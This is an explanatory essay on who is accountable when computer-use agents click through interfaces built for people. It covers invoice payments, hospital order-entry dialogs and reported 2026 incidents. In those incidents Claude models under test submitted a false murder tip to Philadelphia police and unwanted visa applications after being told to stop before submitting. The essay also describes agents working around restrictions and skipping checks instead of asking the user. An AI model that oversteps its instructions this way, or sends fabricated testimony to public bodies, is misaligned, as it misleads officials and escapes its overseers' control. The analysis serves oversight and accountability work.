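# Accountability when an AI clicks through an interface built for humans

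## The three controls and what they assume about the person clicking

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard controls made for people. Most business software guards against mistakes and fraud with controls designed for human operators. A confirmation dialog asks the operator to confirm an action before it takes effect. An audit log records which account did what and when, so that someone can reconstruct events later. A two-person rule, which banks call maker-checker or four-eyes, requires two people to act before something takes effect. All three rely on a click being evidence that a particular person looked and decided. When an agent does the clicking, that evidence is weaker, and it is harder to say who is accountable for the result.

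A clerk in a company's accounts department has an invoice for $14,800 from a regular supplier. The clerk logs in to the payments system, enters the amount and the bank account number printed on the invoice, and clicks Pay. A dialog appears with the message "This account number differs from the one on file. Continue?" The supplier may have changed banks, but a forged invoice would look the same. The clerk phones the supplier, confirms that it has changed banks, and clicks Continue. The system records the time, the clerk's user name and the payment in the audit log, then puts the payment in a queue. A finance manager checks the payment against the invoice and approves it, and the system sends the money.

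The dialog contributed only one line of text. The clerk did the checking, mentally and by telephone. The control works only if the operator can notice that something is wrong and fears the consequences enough to stop. People click through familiar dialogs out of habit, so it sometimes fails even with a human at the keyboard.

People use the log mainly after the fact. It records which account was used, and the reader infers who used it. That inference depends on the session, the period during which a system attributes everything done under one login to the account holder. The user enters a password to start the session, but most systems do not check who is at the keyboard after that, so the log correctly identifies the clerk only if the clerk is the one acting.

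The second approval makes theft harder because a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice. It also catches honest mistakes, if the two people make their mistakes independently. A manager who approves whatever the clerk submits, because the clerk is usually right, adds little protection.

### How an agent operates a screen

The AI model inside an agent cannot operate a mouse itself. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes a loop in which a surrounding program, which engineers call a harness, gives the model a task and a screenshot. The model returns an action, such as a click at a certain position, a key press or some text to type. The harness performs the action and sends back a new screenshot. This repeats until the model returns no further action. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division of labour in the wider class of agents that do office work, with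 the model making decisions and the harness carrying them out.

As a result, the model works from a series of stills, whereas a person watches the screen continuously. In *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked which of ten standard rules of interface design hold for agents. Agents can miss feedback that appears briefly, or only while the pointer hovers over something, because it can come and go between two screenshots. They think the rule on error prevention carries over unchanged, so a clearly worded dialog that stays on the screen ought to help an agent too. When they redesigned test interfaces to keep important information visible and controls consistent, among other changes, success rates rose by as much as 46 percentage points on the affected tasks, though most of the models they tested were small.

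Batching creates another gap. The model may return several actions at once, and OpenAI tells developers to run them all in order before taking the next screenshot. If a warning appears after the first click, a later key press in the same batch could dismiss it before the model receives a screenshot of it.

Programs normally exchange data through an application programming interface (API), a channel built for software, and someone has to build a connection for each application. An agent that uses the screen needs no such connection, as Franzen (2026) points out in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, and can start on any program that a person can use. However, a company can use an API to limit what a program may do, for instance by letting it read invoices but not pay them. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a whitepaper for the digital identity standards body OpenID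 Foundation, South and colleagues (2025) warn that agents which control visual interfaces bypass those limits. Such an agent can do whatever the person's login allows.

An agent usually acts through the person's own login. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find the cause of a stray scrollbar, walking away, and coming back to see the machine open a window in Willison's regular Firefox. Willison had not told the model to use any browser automation. A browser in daily use tends to hold live logins, and an application that receives clicks through one of them treats those clicks as an ordinary user's. OpenAI recommends running agents in an isolated browser or a virtual machine, which protects the user's computer but does not change whose account the agent uses once it has logged in. A company could give the agent its own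 login, known as a non-person account, but somebody would have to create it and decide what it may do, while using an employee's login takes no setup.

Robotic process automation (RPA), which is older than these agents, imitates a person's clicks and typing to carry out a fixed routine. Each running script is called a bot. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) note in *CUAAudit* that such scripted automation worked in controlled settings but broke when interfaces changed and needed constant upkeep. A bot that pays invoices cannot interpret the warning about the account number. It halts unless a programmer has anticipated pop-up windows and written a line that presses Continue on all of them. That line is crude, but an investigator can find it and ask who wrote it. An agent reads the warning and chooses a response on the spot, and it may choose a different one next time.

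### What agents can do in late 2026

OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists filling in online forms and updating customer records among the jobs the model can take over. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% on OSWorld, a benchmark whose typical task takes a person about two minutes. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scored the intermediate steps instead of only the end state, and the same model reached 75.7%. Clicking errors were among the failures seen across models.

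Longer tasks are harder for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, which resembles the invoice example, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must read a policy document, match receipts against bank records, react to an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency before it submits. At the benchmark's launch in June, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned a partial score of 54.8%. By September, on the subset of tasks that run offline, GPT-6 Astra had a partial score of 72.6% and Claude Opus 5 had 70.2%.

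Partial scores give credit for each requirement met, so they do not show how many tasks the newer models finish. This matters a lot for payments because an agent that got every field right except the bank account number would earn most of the marks, even if the money went to a thief.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced further improvements in computer use in November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the new Astra beats its predecessor by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Paying one invoice is a short job compared with these tests, so a current agent will probably get it right most of the time, and the controls are there for when it doesn't.

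### Three senses of accountability

When something goes wrong, people who ask who is accountable may mean any of three things. They may want to know who can be shown to have acted, which is a question of attribution that the audit log exists to answer. They may want to know who has a duty to give reasons to a manager, an auditor or a court. Or they may want to know who pays.

The three questions can have different answers even in an office without any AI. If the clerk pays a forged invoice, the log identifies the clerk, but both the clerk and the manager who approved it have to explain. The company loses $14,800 unless it can recover the money from a bank or an insurer. The questions are still connected, because the company can use the log to find out whom to ask, and the explanation helps settle who should bear the loss.

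Writing about agents often blurs this. Xu and colleagues define delegated work as work that an agent does for someone else and for which it is "accountable for the result". In context, they mean that somebody checks the agent's output against the task. That is a reasonable requirement for software, but it leaves all three questions open. An agent has no money and no job from which it could be dismissed. Explaining and paying fall to people and organisations. The obvious candidate is the deployer, the person or organisation that sets the agent to work and on whose behalf it acts.

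### The invoice again, with an agent as clerk

Now suppose the clerk opens an agent and tells it to pay every invoice in a folder and clear any warnings. The folder contains the $14,800 invoice, which this time is a forgery.

After the agent enters the payment, the next screenshot contains the warning about the account number, but the agent may not stop. In the tests for *OSWorld 2.0*, agents using mid-2026 models tended to guess when they should have asked the user, skipped checks, and spent under 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as asking when the answer could change the outcome and waiting for the user on consequential decisions. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4% on its internal safety test for computer use, where lower is better, compared with 22.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. So the ability to notice a mistake may well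 remain when an agent replaces a clerk, but the fear of consequences does not. Training can make a model cautious, but the developer sets that caution in advance for every customer, regardless of what this company would do to a clerk who lost $14,800.

Developers can put a person back at this point. OpenAI's guide advises that an agent ask its user immediately before it confirms a financial transaction. This prompt comes from the agent's own product and is separate from the dialog in the payments system. But under the same guide, an agent may accept another application's "are you sure?" warnings without asking again if the user's original instruction allowed it, as this clerk's did. The clerk could therefore approve a $14,800 payment without seeing the warning about the account number. OpenAI also advises that agents stop at unexpected warnings and explain the risk when they ask for confirmation,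 so a carefully designed product would pass the message on, but the payments system cannot make it do so.

The log entry still shows the time, the clerk's user name and the payment, as it did before. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025), summarising the OpenID whitepaper, says current systems cannot distinguish a user's action from an action by the user's agent. It describes a remedy in which the agent has a distinct credential showing its authority to act for the user. The OpenID Foundation (2026) has since told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that properly assessing the security of agents requires asking how their actions trace back to responsible parties.

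There may be a better record than the log. The harness took a screenshot before each batch of actions, and if someone kept those images, they show what the model was shown before it continued. Nobody could recover that much about a human clerk's glance at a dialog. But the images are stored with the agent's product, outside the payments system, and an auditor who reads only the log has no reason to look for them. The auditor will go to the clerk, who can explain the instruction but not why the agent clicked. The company has lost the money, and whether it can pass any of the loss to the agent's supplier depends on their contract and the law.

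That leaves the manager, whose queue shows a payment entered by the clerk. The manager knows that this clerk phones suppliers about changed bank details, so he assumes the call was made and approves the payment, but nobody called. If the manager also uses an agent, and it runs on the same model and looks at the same invoice, there is little reason to expect it to catch what the clerk's agent missed. Two different models would be less likely to miss the same things. Sumyk and Kosovan had five models judge from a final screenshot whether an agent had completed its task, and even the strong ones disagreed substantially in some cases. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both long superseded, matched the benchmark's own verdict on 71% and 75% of the Windows tasks, respectively. Newer models would presumably do better, but a single screenshot may not contain the information that any model would need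 to judge. A good forgery looks right on the screen to both agents, and the way to expose it is to phone the supplier.

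## Visa applications and a false police tip submitted by Claude

In the invoice example, the payment went through the account of a real clerk, whom an auditor could question. But many public websites accept forms from anyone, so the receiving office has only the sender's word for who they are. Between May and August 2026, AI models that Anthropic was testing used such forms at two public bodies in the United States to apply for visas that nobody wanted and to report a sighting that never happened.

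Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so the details about the receiving sites come mainly from the police, a State Department spokesman and journalists. In the report's other cases, Claude got around technical limits or restrictions on access to data. Anthropic considers everything in the report significantly less severe than the security incidents it disclosed on 30 July and 9 September.

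### The tip to the Philadelphia police

Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models that Anthropic sells to businesses, submitted the police tip during a test. In *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), ABC News quotes the company as saying that the model was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Its instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms.

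One of the random pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department asks the public for information about open homicide cases. The model filled in the tip form as if it were a witness, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and naming a street that appeared on the page. It asked the police to contact it if the information was relevant but left the name and contact fields blank, as IANS reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The ban on entering personal data may explain the blanks, in which case a rule meant to limit harm also made the false tip anonymous.

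The model submitted the form at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. The police describe the test as an automated process, so there was probably nobody to consult first.

The website stored the tip and sent the department a notification email, which went to spam. The tip never reached the Real-Time Crime Center, where staff would have vetted it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). No one at the department knew the tip existed.

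Anthropic did not know about the tip either. It had begun reviewing old test transcripts in July, starting with its cybersecurity tests and leaving those it considered lower-risk until last, as Novaknown recounts in *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Reviewers reached this test on 28 September, 72 days after the submission. The company shut down the test process that day and added a validation step for future tests. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and met them the next day. Officers searched the tip records only after that, and found the entry, with the email still in the spam folder.

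The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic says it told the police as soon as it had finished its technical review. That is a fair reason to take some time over a full account, but the company was sure enough on 28 September to stop the test, and it could have made a short call to the police that day without finishing the review. The tip concerned a real killing, and for all Anthropic knew, a detective was following up the tip.

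The police also credited their own safeguards, including human review, with limiting the damage. In fact, a spam filter stopped the tip before anyone reviewed it, and officials have not explained why the filter caught it. Human review might well have caught it too, since a witness who asks for a call but leaves no number would look odd. If the filter caught the tip because it lacked contact details, it could also hide a message from a real witness who is afraid to give a name.

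### The visa applications

In a separate test, Anthropic told Claude to fill out forms and stop before the final step. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Claude instead submitted forms to a government website, and that Anthropic did not name the site. Novaknown quotes the company's explanation that Claude "several times" submitted the form by mistake, "expecting there to be an additional confirmation page".

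A State Department spokesman separately disclosed that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents submitted 20 applications, all incomplete, after practice environments had failed to load. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the applications were for nonimmigrant visas, which cover temporary visits, and that the agents submitted one in May and 19 in August. The State Department had processed none of them when Anthropic's reviewers found the activity.

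These are probably two descriptions of the same incident, since both involve a test, a government site and a form that the model should not have sent. Cross's detail about the practice environments would also explain how a form-filling exercise ended up on a live site, if the model turned to the real form when the imitation was unavailable. However, Novaknown treats the test in which the model was supposed to stop before submitting as only related to the visa applications, so it is an inference that the two incidents are the same.

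It is also unclear how far the applications got. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes the New York Times as saying that the agents "filled out" applications, while the other accounts say that they submitted them. The difference matters because the usual online application for a nonimmigrant visa, Form DS-160, ends with a page where the applicant signs electronically and certifies under penalty of perjury that the answers are true. Others may help prepare the form, but the applicant normally has to click the signature button personally.

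If the model fully submitted the applications, it clicked that button 20 times for applicants who did not exist. If it abandoned them partway, it may never have reached the signing page. The word "incomplete" makes the second reading somewhat more likely for most of the 20, because online forms of this kind usually don't let anyone continue while required answers are missing. But Anthropic's remark about an expected confirmation page suggests that in some cases the model pressed a button that turned out to be the last one.

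No one processed the applications, but that is less reassuring than it sounds, because an online form alone does not get anyone a visa. The applicant normally also has to pay a fee and attend an interview with a consular officer. An agent cannot attend an interview, so this requirement would have stopped the applications even if all 20 forms had been perfect. The Philadelphia tip line had no similar safeguard, because the police want tips from people who will never come in.

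### Why the model pressed the button

Expecting another page was understandable, because designers often put a summary or a warning between the last question and the submission. *Review and Submit*, a guide from California State University, Northridge, recommends warning users before they finalise an action they cannot undo, so that they don't submit a form by mistake. A model trained on many websites could easily come to expect such a page.

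But each site's designers decide whether to include the page, and nobody filling in a form can see what a button does until they press it. An instruction to stop before the final step therefore works only if the site makes clear which step is final. A person who was unsure would probably stop early, at least on a visa form, because a false application could get them into trouble. The model apparently went ahead because it expected a confirmation dialog where it could still stop, and that expectation seems to have made it less careful. People do the same when they click quickly through a checkout because they trust the shop to show the total again.

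Anthropic could have removed the guesswork by making the harness, the software that carries out the model's clicks, refuse to send any form to an outside site, whatever the model decided. That would be too restrictive for most customers, who want forms sent, but it suits a test in which no form should go out.

The timing reflects badly on the company. By August it had publicly disclosed that its models had reached the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It was already checking old transcripts, and had sensibly started with the most dangerous tests. Yet Claude submitted 19 of the 20 visa applications that month, so a test with access to a live government site was still running during the review. Checking the transcript of the single application in May could have prevented the rest.

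### What the submissions were evidence of

A submission through a public form proves only that something loaded the page and sent certain text at a certain time. Officials base any further conclusions on assumptions about people. For example, few people fill in a long visa application unless they want to travel. Police vet tips partly because hoaxers send false ones, but even a hoaxer is a person who can fear prosecution.

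A declaration under penalty of perjury makes this reasoning explicit. Its value comes from a particular person accepting the risk of punishment if the answers are false, since it adds no facts to the form. When no applicant exists, nobody has accepted that risk, so the declaration is worthless as evidence even if every field is correct. Prosecuting someone else for it would be difficult, because laws against false statements generally require that the person knew the statement was false. No one at Anthropic knew about the Philadelphia tip until ten weeks after it was submitted. Whether the law would treat such a submission as the company's own act is a separate question that depends on the rules for electronic transactions.

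Anthropic says that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task". That may well be right, and it counts against the idea that Claude set out to deceive the police. But the form could not convey that context because, as Novaknown points out, a tip box cannot distinguish example content from testimony. The police objected to text that arrived "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide", and that objection holds regardless of what Claude was doing.

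Only the sender's records could show where the tip came from. The police had its text but didn't know its source until Anthropic told them. The transcript of the test then confirmed the source, much as stored screenshots could show what happened to the $14,800 payment.

That worked because Anthropic kept the transcripts, eventually read them and was willing to report what it found. Anthropic had also both developed and deployed the model, so it was clear whom to ask. Accountability would be harder if a paying customer had deployed it. The customer might not keep a transcript or might have no reason to read it, and the police would have to work out which of two companies to approach, assuming they knew an AI model was involved. A label identifying the sender as an AI agent would have helped here, since Anthropic had no motive to hide, but Amazon and Perplexity are disputing in court whether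 a site can require one.

### Anthropic's explanation and its remedies

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't finish a job the way it was told to, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The company says it is changing its training to make this less likely.

The label "persistence" only partly fits the visa case. If Cross is right about the practice environments, the model was persistent in this sense when it carried on with a live government site. But pressing a button in the belief that another page would follow was a mistake about the website, and a model that gave up more readily could still make it. The label fits the police tip even less. Nothing was blocking the model, and it had permission to submit forms, but it showed no sign of having considered that a real detective might read the tip. Training against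 persistence may not do much to prevent that.

A summary on the Korean PyTorch user forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), reports that Anthropic thinks it could have avoided some of the failures by specifying the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries of each test. The Philadelphia instructions instead listed forbidden actions and ended with a vague catch-all, so the model had to decide for itself whether a false sighting was "destructive". But Anthropic also accepts that vague tasks come up every day in ordinary use, so it combines training with other defences, such as classifiers that screen a model's activity for signs of trouble.

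Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations and says it will keep it off until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch behaviour like this. That protects public offices from Anthropic's tests, but not from customers who run the same models on the open web. A customer who tells an agent to try out a few things on a website has given it much the same instruction as the one that led to the murder tip.

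Anthropic's judgement that the incidents had minimal real-world impact appears correct from what has been reported. The police found no sign of a breach of their systems, and no traveller or suspect was harmed. But the low impact owed a lot to the recipients' spam filter and visa process. Venkat Margapuri of Villanova University, quoted by Novaknown, calls unauthorised form submission "a high-risk action". That description is a better guide to future cases than the outcome of these two.

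### The White House demand

The visa applications prompted the first action of a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that President Trump announced it on 4 October, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The task force told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and to remedy it immediately. Gold calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. Cross reports that the task force also demanded cooperation with law enforcement and described the requirement as "not optional". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

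The reporting requirement may have little binding force. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) describes the reporting as mandatory but notes that the administration has not specified any enforcement process or penalties. In the United States, the executive branch generally needs statutory authority to impose duties on private companies, which an announcement does not provide. The FTC can legally order companies to file special reports, so its chairman's role in the task force could matter. Companies may also comply just to avoid a conflict with the White House. Anthropic had briefed the White House on these cases without any such order.

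The demand covers only part of accountability. It would require companies to explain what happened and put it right, but it does not specify who would pay compensation if a false tip led to a wrongful arrest.

A duty to report immediately would not have helped the Philadelphia police much either. A company can report only what it has found, and for 72 of the 81 days nobody at Anthropic had read the transcript, so the duty would have saved the police at most nine days. Unless companies also had to check transcripts, the duty could even make things worse, since a company that read fewer of them would have less to report. A rule requiring companies to promptly check what their agents had sent to outside sites would have been more useful, and might have stopped the visa applications after the first one.

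## Confirmation screens in hospital order-entry systems

When Claude submitted visa forms by mistake, it expected a confirmation page that apparently did not exist. Hospitals have many such screens in their order-entry systems, which clinicians use to enter and sign orders for drugs, tests and procedures. These systems interrupt clinicians with dialogs about the patient's identity, the dose and possible drug interactions. Researchers have tested some of these dialogs in randomised trials with thousands of clinicians, so there is good evidence of how they affect human users.

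### Counting orders for the wrong patient

A doctor with two patients' records open may order a blood thinner for the wrong patient. If she notices, she cancels the order, reenters it for the right one, and probably tells nobody. Voluntary reports once suggested that an average hospital had nine wrong-patient orders a year, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, which describes the work of patient-safety researcher Jason Adelman and his colleagues.

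Adelman's group searched order records for signs that clinicians had corrected a mistake, instead of waiting for someone to report it. Their measure, retract-and-reorder, counts orders that a clinician places for one patient, cancels within 10 minutes, and then places for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. The researchers telephoned clinicians soon after such events to ask what had happened. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports that 170 of 223 flagged events (76%) were real wrong-patient orders. Using the measure, the researchers estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia University puts the rate at 58 per 100,000 orders. One in six clinicians had made the mistake at least once, and one in 37 inpatients had received an order meant for someone else.

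The clinician noticed all of these mistakes. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* that the measure misses errors that reach the patient and cause harm. They defend it on the grounds that near misses have the same causes as harmful errors and are up to 100 times as common, which gives researchers enough events to run a trial. That assumption is reasonable for human clinicians, who presumably notice a fairly steady share of their own slips.

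Researchers also learned from the telephone calls that interruptions accounted for 80.6% of wrong-patient orders. Typically a doctor opened a second record to deal with a question, then forgot to switch back. Clicking on the neighbouring name in a list, which they had thought caused most of these errors, accounted for only 10.6%.

### One click against a few keystrokes

Adelman and colleagues ran their trial from December 2010 to June 2011, with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. They randomly assigned the clinicians to three groups. One group saw a dialog with the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen, and had to click once to confirm. Another group had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before they could open the order screen. The third group saw neither dialog.

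The single click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (95% confidence interval, 2% to 28%), and retyping reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). Columbia University gives the second figure as 41%. The click probably helped a little and retyping clearly helped more, but retyping still left most of the errors in place.

A hospital in the Bronx later tried a similar dialog in its emergency department that asked for the patient's initials and year of birth. Lombardi (2016) reports in *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* that the dialog covered about three-quarters of the screen, leaving the header with the patient's details visible. A clinician in a hurry could copy the answers from the header without thinking about who the patient was.

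Near misses nevertheless fell by 35% over eight weeks. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, so it is weaker evidence than the trial. Staff told Lombardi that the dialog made them realise they had the wrong patient before they had typed anything. This suggests that the typing mattered less than the pause, during which they looked at the name again. A study by Green and colleagues, which Lombardi cites, supports this. They simply kept a verification dialog on the screen for 2.5 seconds before anyone could close it, and wrong-patient orders fell by about 30% in the short term. Clinicians in that study backed out of one ordering session in 200 because they had selected the wrong patient.

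A 2016 US federal safety guide recommended stopping clinicians from having several records open at once, which seems sensible if interruptions cause most of the errors. *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (Adelman et al., 2019) tested this with 3,356 clinicians and more than 12 million orders. Half could open only one record and half could open up to four. The one-record group had 90.7 wrong-patient sessions per 100,000 and the four-record group had 88.0, a difference well within chance. The trial could have missed a modest benefit, because clinicians allowed four records placed orders with only one open about two-thirds of the time, so the groups differed less than planned.

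The guide has since dropped the recommendation. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* explains that clinicians limited to one record had reported risky workarounds, such as using a colleague's login. A restriction meant to prevent one kind of error thus led some clinicians to place orders under another person's name, so the audit log recorded the wrong person.

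Retyping also takes time. Lombardi reports that clinicians needed 6.2 seconds per session at first and 4.0 seconds once they were used to it, and gives 6.6 seconds for the dialog in Adelman's trial. If about 90 sessions in 100,000 contain a wrong-patient order, as in the 2019 trial, and retyping prevents 40% of them, it would prevent 36 near misses per 100,000 sessions. At 6.6 seconds per session, that would take about 183 hours of clinicians' time, or roughly five hours per near miss. This calculation mixes figures from different trials and counts only errors that clinicians would have caught anyway. The real benefit of retyping is preventing errors that nobody would have caught, which have not been counted.

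Some hospitals have reduced these errors without adding a dialog. When one neonatal unit changed newborns' temporary names from the likes of Babygirl Jackson and Babygirl Johnson to Wendysgirl Jackson and Brendagirl Johnson, the odds of a near miss fell by 36%, Columbia University reports. Patient photographs also seem to help. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* found fewer wrong-patient orders when a photograph appeared at the top of the record, and Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds at a children's hospital system. Both photograph studies were observational, and patients with a photograph may differ from those without one in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

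### How often clinicians dismiss drug alerts

Patient-identity dialogs show the same question every time. Drug alerts also appear constantly, though they are meant to appear only when something may be wrong. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) counted 4.4 million alerts at two hospitals in Saudi Arabia, and clinicians overrode 95% of them. There were 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. In 38% of cases, clinicians gave no reason for the override.

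A high override rate does not by itself show that clinicians are careless, because an alert about a duplicate drug, for example, may be technically correct but clinically pointless. *Alert Fatigue*, a primer from the US government's patient-safety site, AHRQ PSNet, warns that fatigue grows as clinicians see more alerts. AHRQ PSNet also summarises a hospital study in which clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts over three years. It reports that nearly all the overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts were appropriate, but most overrides of alerts about kidney function or age were not. In the Saudi hospitals, by contrast, reviewers found the most inappropriate overrides among allergy alerts. So a hospital cannot assume that an alert is useless just because clinicians at another hospital were right to ignore it.

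A doctor who has already dismissed twenty pointless alerts that day will probably dismiss the next one before reading it. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), argues in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* that an unnecessary alert does harm even if people click past it, because it makes the next necessary one easier to miss. Doctors at UCSF were receiving 30,000 computer alerts a month, and pharmacists were receiving 160,000.

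### The 2013 overdose in San Francisco

In 2013 a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disorder entered UCSF's children's hospital for a routine colonoscopy. He took one 160 mg tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day. That evening the hospital gave him 38½ tablets at once.

The error began when a pharmacist asked the resident, a doctor in training, to change her original order so that the dose would come to 160 mg. That order had been in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and Salber explains in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* that the system kept whichever unit the doctor had used last. When the resident typed 160, meaning 160 mg in total, the system treated it as 160 mg per kilogram. This multiplied the intended dose by the boy's weight in kilograms, which must have been about 38½.

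The system detected the overdose and showed the resident an alert, but she clicked past it. According to AHRQ PSNet, colleagues had told her to ignore the alerts. She also had good reason to think the order was right, because she had just typed the number the pharmacist wanted. Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, adds that the system did not distinguish serious errors from minor inaccuracies, so the alert for a 38-fold overdose looked much like one for a rounding difference.

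The pharmacist also received an alert and clicked past it. In Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter describes pharmacists working four to a room the size of a camper van while alerts appeared for nearly every drug. The pharmacist's review was formally a second check by a second professional, but both professionals expected to see 160, and the screen showed 160 with the wrong unit beside it.

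The order then went to a $7 million dispensing robot. Years earlier, a technician would have poured the tablets from a jar, and Wachter thinks the technician would have stopped halfway to ask the pharmacist what was going on. The robot could reliably pick the right drug in the ordered quantity, but it could not check whether that quantity made sense.

The nurse, who was covering an unfamiliar ward, did question the dose because it seemed like a lot to her. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) recounts that she thought about asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead she scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the system indicated that she needed 38 more. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, but took the scan as confirmation. The scan only compares the tablet in the nurse's hand with the order, and Wachter says the barcode's job at that stage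 is to "defend the order". The scan can catch the wrong drug or the wrong patient, but it could not catch this error because the order itself was wrong.

The patient didn't catch the mistake either, because his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, and he swallowed them all. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) reports that the staff found the mistake only when he complained of anxiety, confusion and tingling that left him "numb all over". He later had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived after about an extra week in intensive care.

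The order-entry system would have shown correctly who had signed, who had approved and who had scanned. But that record would have been badly misleading as evidence that three professionals had agreed to give a boy 38½ tablets, because the doctor and the pharmacist did not know they were agreeing to it and the nurse relied on them.

UCSF fired none of them, and later changed both its software and its procedures. Wachter does not think hospitals should always blame the system. He objects when staff don't clean their hands, because the rule is reasonable and easy to follow with a gel dispenser every three feet. It would be hard to hold the resident to that standard when almost everyone around her was ignoring alerts too.

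PSQH's *Small Effort, Big Payoff… Automated Maximum Dose Alerts with Hard Stops* argues for hard stops, which are limits that a clinician cannot click past. It describes a patient who died after receiving more than three times the maximum dose of an antifungal drug. A warning appeared when the prescriber entered the order, but it did not require a response and disappeared when the prescriber pressed Enter. A hard stop would probably have prevented the overdose.

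But hard stops can cause harm. Researchers tested a near-absolute block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with the drug in Septra, a combination that can cause severe bleeding. The block worked much better than a milder warning, but AHRQ PSNet reports that the researchers ended the trial early because several patients had to wait for treatment they needed. A hard stop makes most sense for orders that almost no patient could need, such as 38½ tablets of Septra at once.

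### AI-drafted orders and who may sign them

In 2026 the two best-known US suppliers of hospital record systems began offering AI that drafts orders. Oracle (2026) announced on 2 February that its Clinical AI Agent could listen to an appointment and draft orders for laboratory tests, imaging and prescriptions. Two days later its rival Epic released AI Charting, which drafts the doctor's notes and suggests orders during the visit, according to Awesome Capital's *Major EHR vendors expand AI tools* (2026). In August Oracle extended its product to billing codes, dictation and summaries of the patient's record.

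As described so far, Oracle's clinical AI agent works inside the record system and does not need to click through the screens, so it is not a computer-use agent, although Oracle calls it an agent. Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent* says that the physician still reviews and approves each order it drafts.

The American Medical Association's *Is order entry a physician-only EHR task?* (2025) explains that nurses, medical assistants and even staff without credentials in the United States may already enter orders under a doctor's direction, if state rules allow it. A scribe who works beside the doctor may enter any type of order but must leave it unsigned for the doctor to review and sign. The doctor is responsible for the details. Staff may complete some routine orders themselves, such as vaccines, if the hospital has a signed policy that specifies what to order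 and when. The association excludes prescriptions, expensive imaging, referrals and procedures from the orders staff may complete this way.

Medicare's conditions for hospitals have long required the ordering practitioner, or another authorised practitioner responsible for the patient, to authenticate each order. Controlled drugs need a stronger form of signature.

An AI drafting tool fits the scribe's role fairly well, except that it may choose orders as well as record them. The association warns that orders entered by staff must not involve medical decision making, which includes choosing the order, the diagnosis attached to it and the reason for it. A tool that drafts an order for a chest X-ray after the doctor says "let's get a chest X-ray" has done clerical work, but if she says she would like to rule out pneumonia and the tool proposes the X-ray, the tool has chosen the test. Oracle's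 product uses the patient's past orders, the doctor's favourites and the hospital's preferences, so it is apparently meant to do more than take dictation. The association wrote its guidance for human staff, but if a scribe may not choose the test, it is hard to see why software should be allowed to unless the doctor really reviews the choice.

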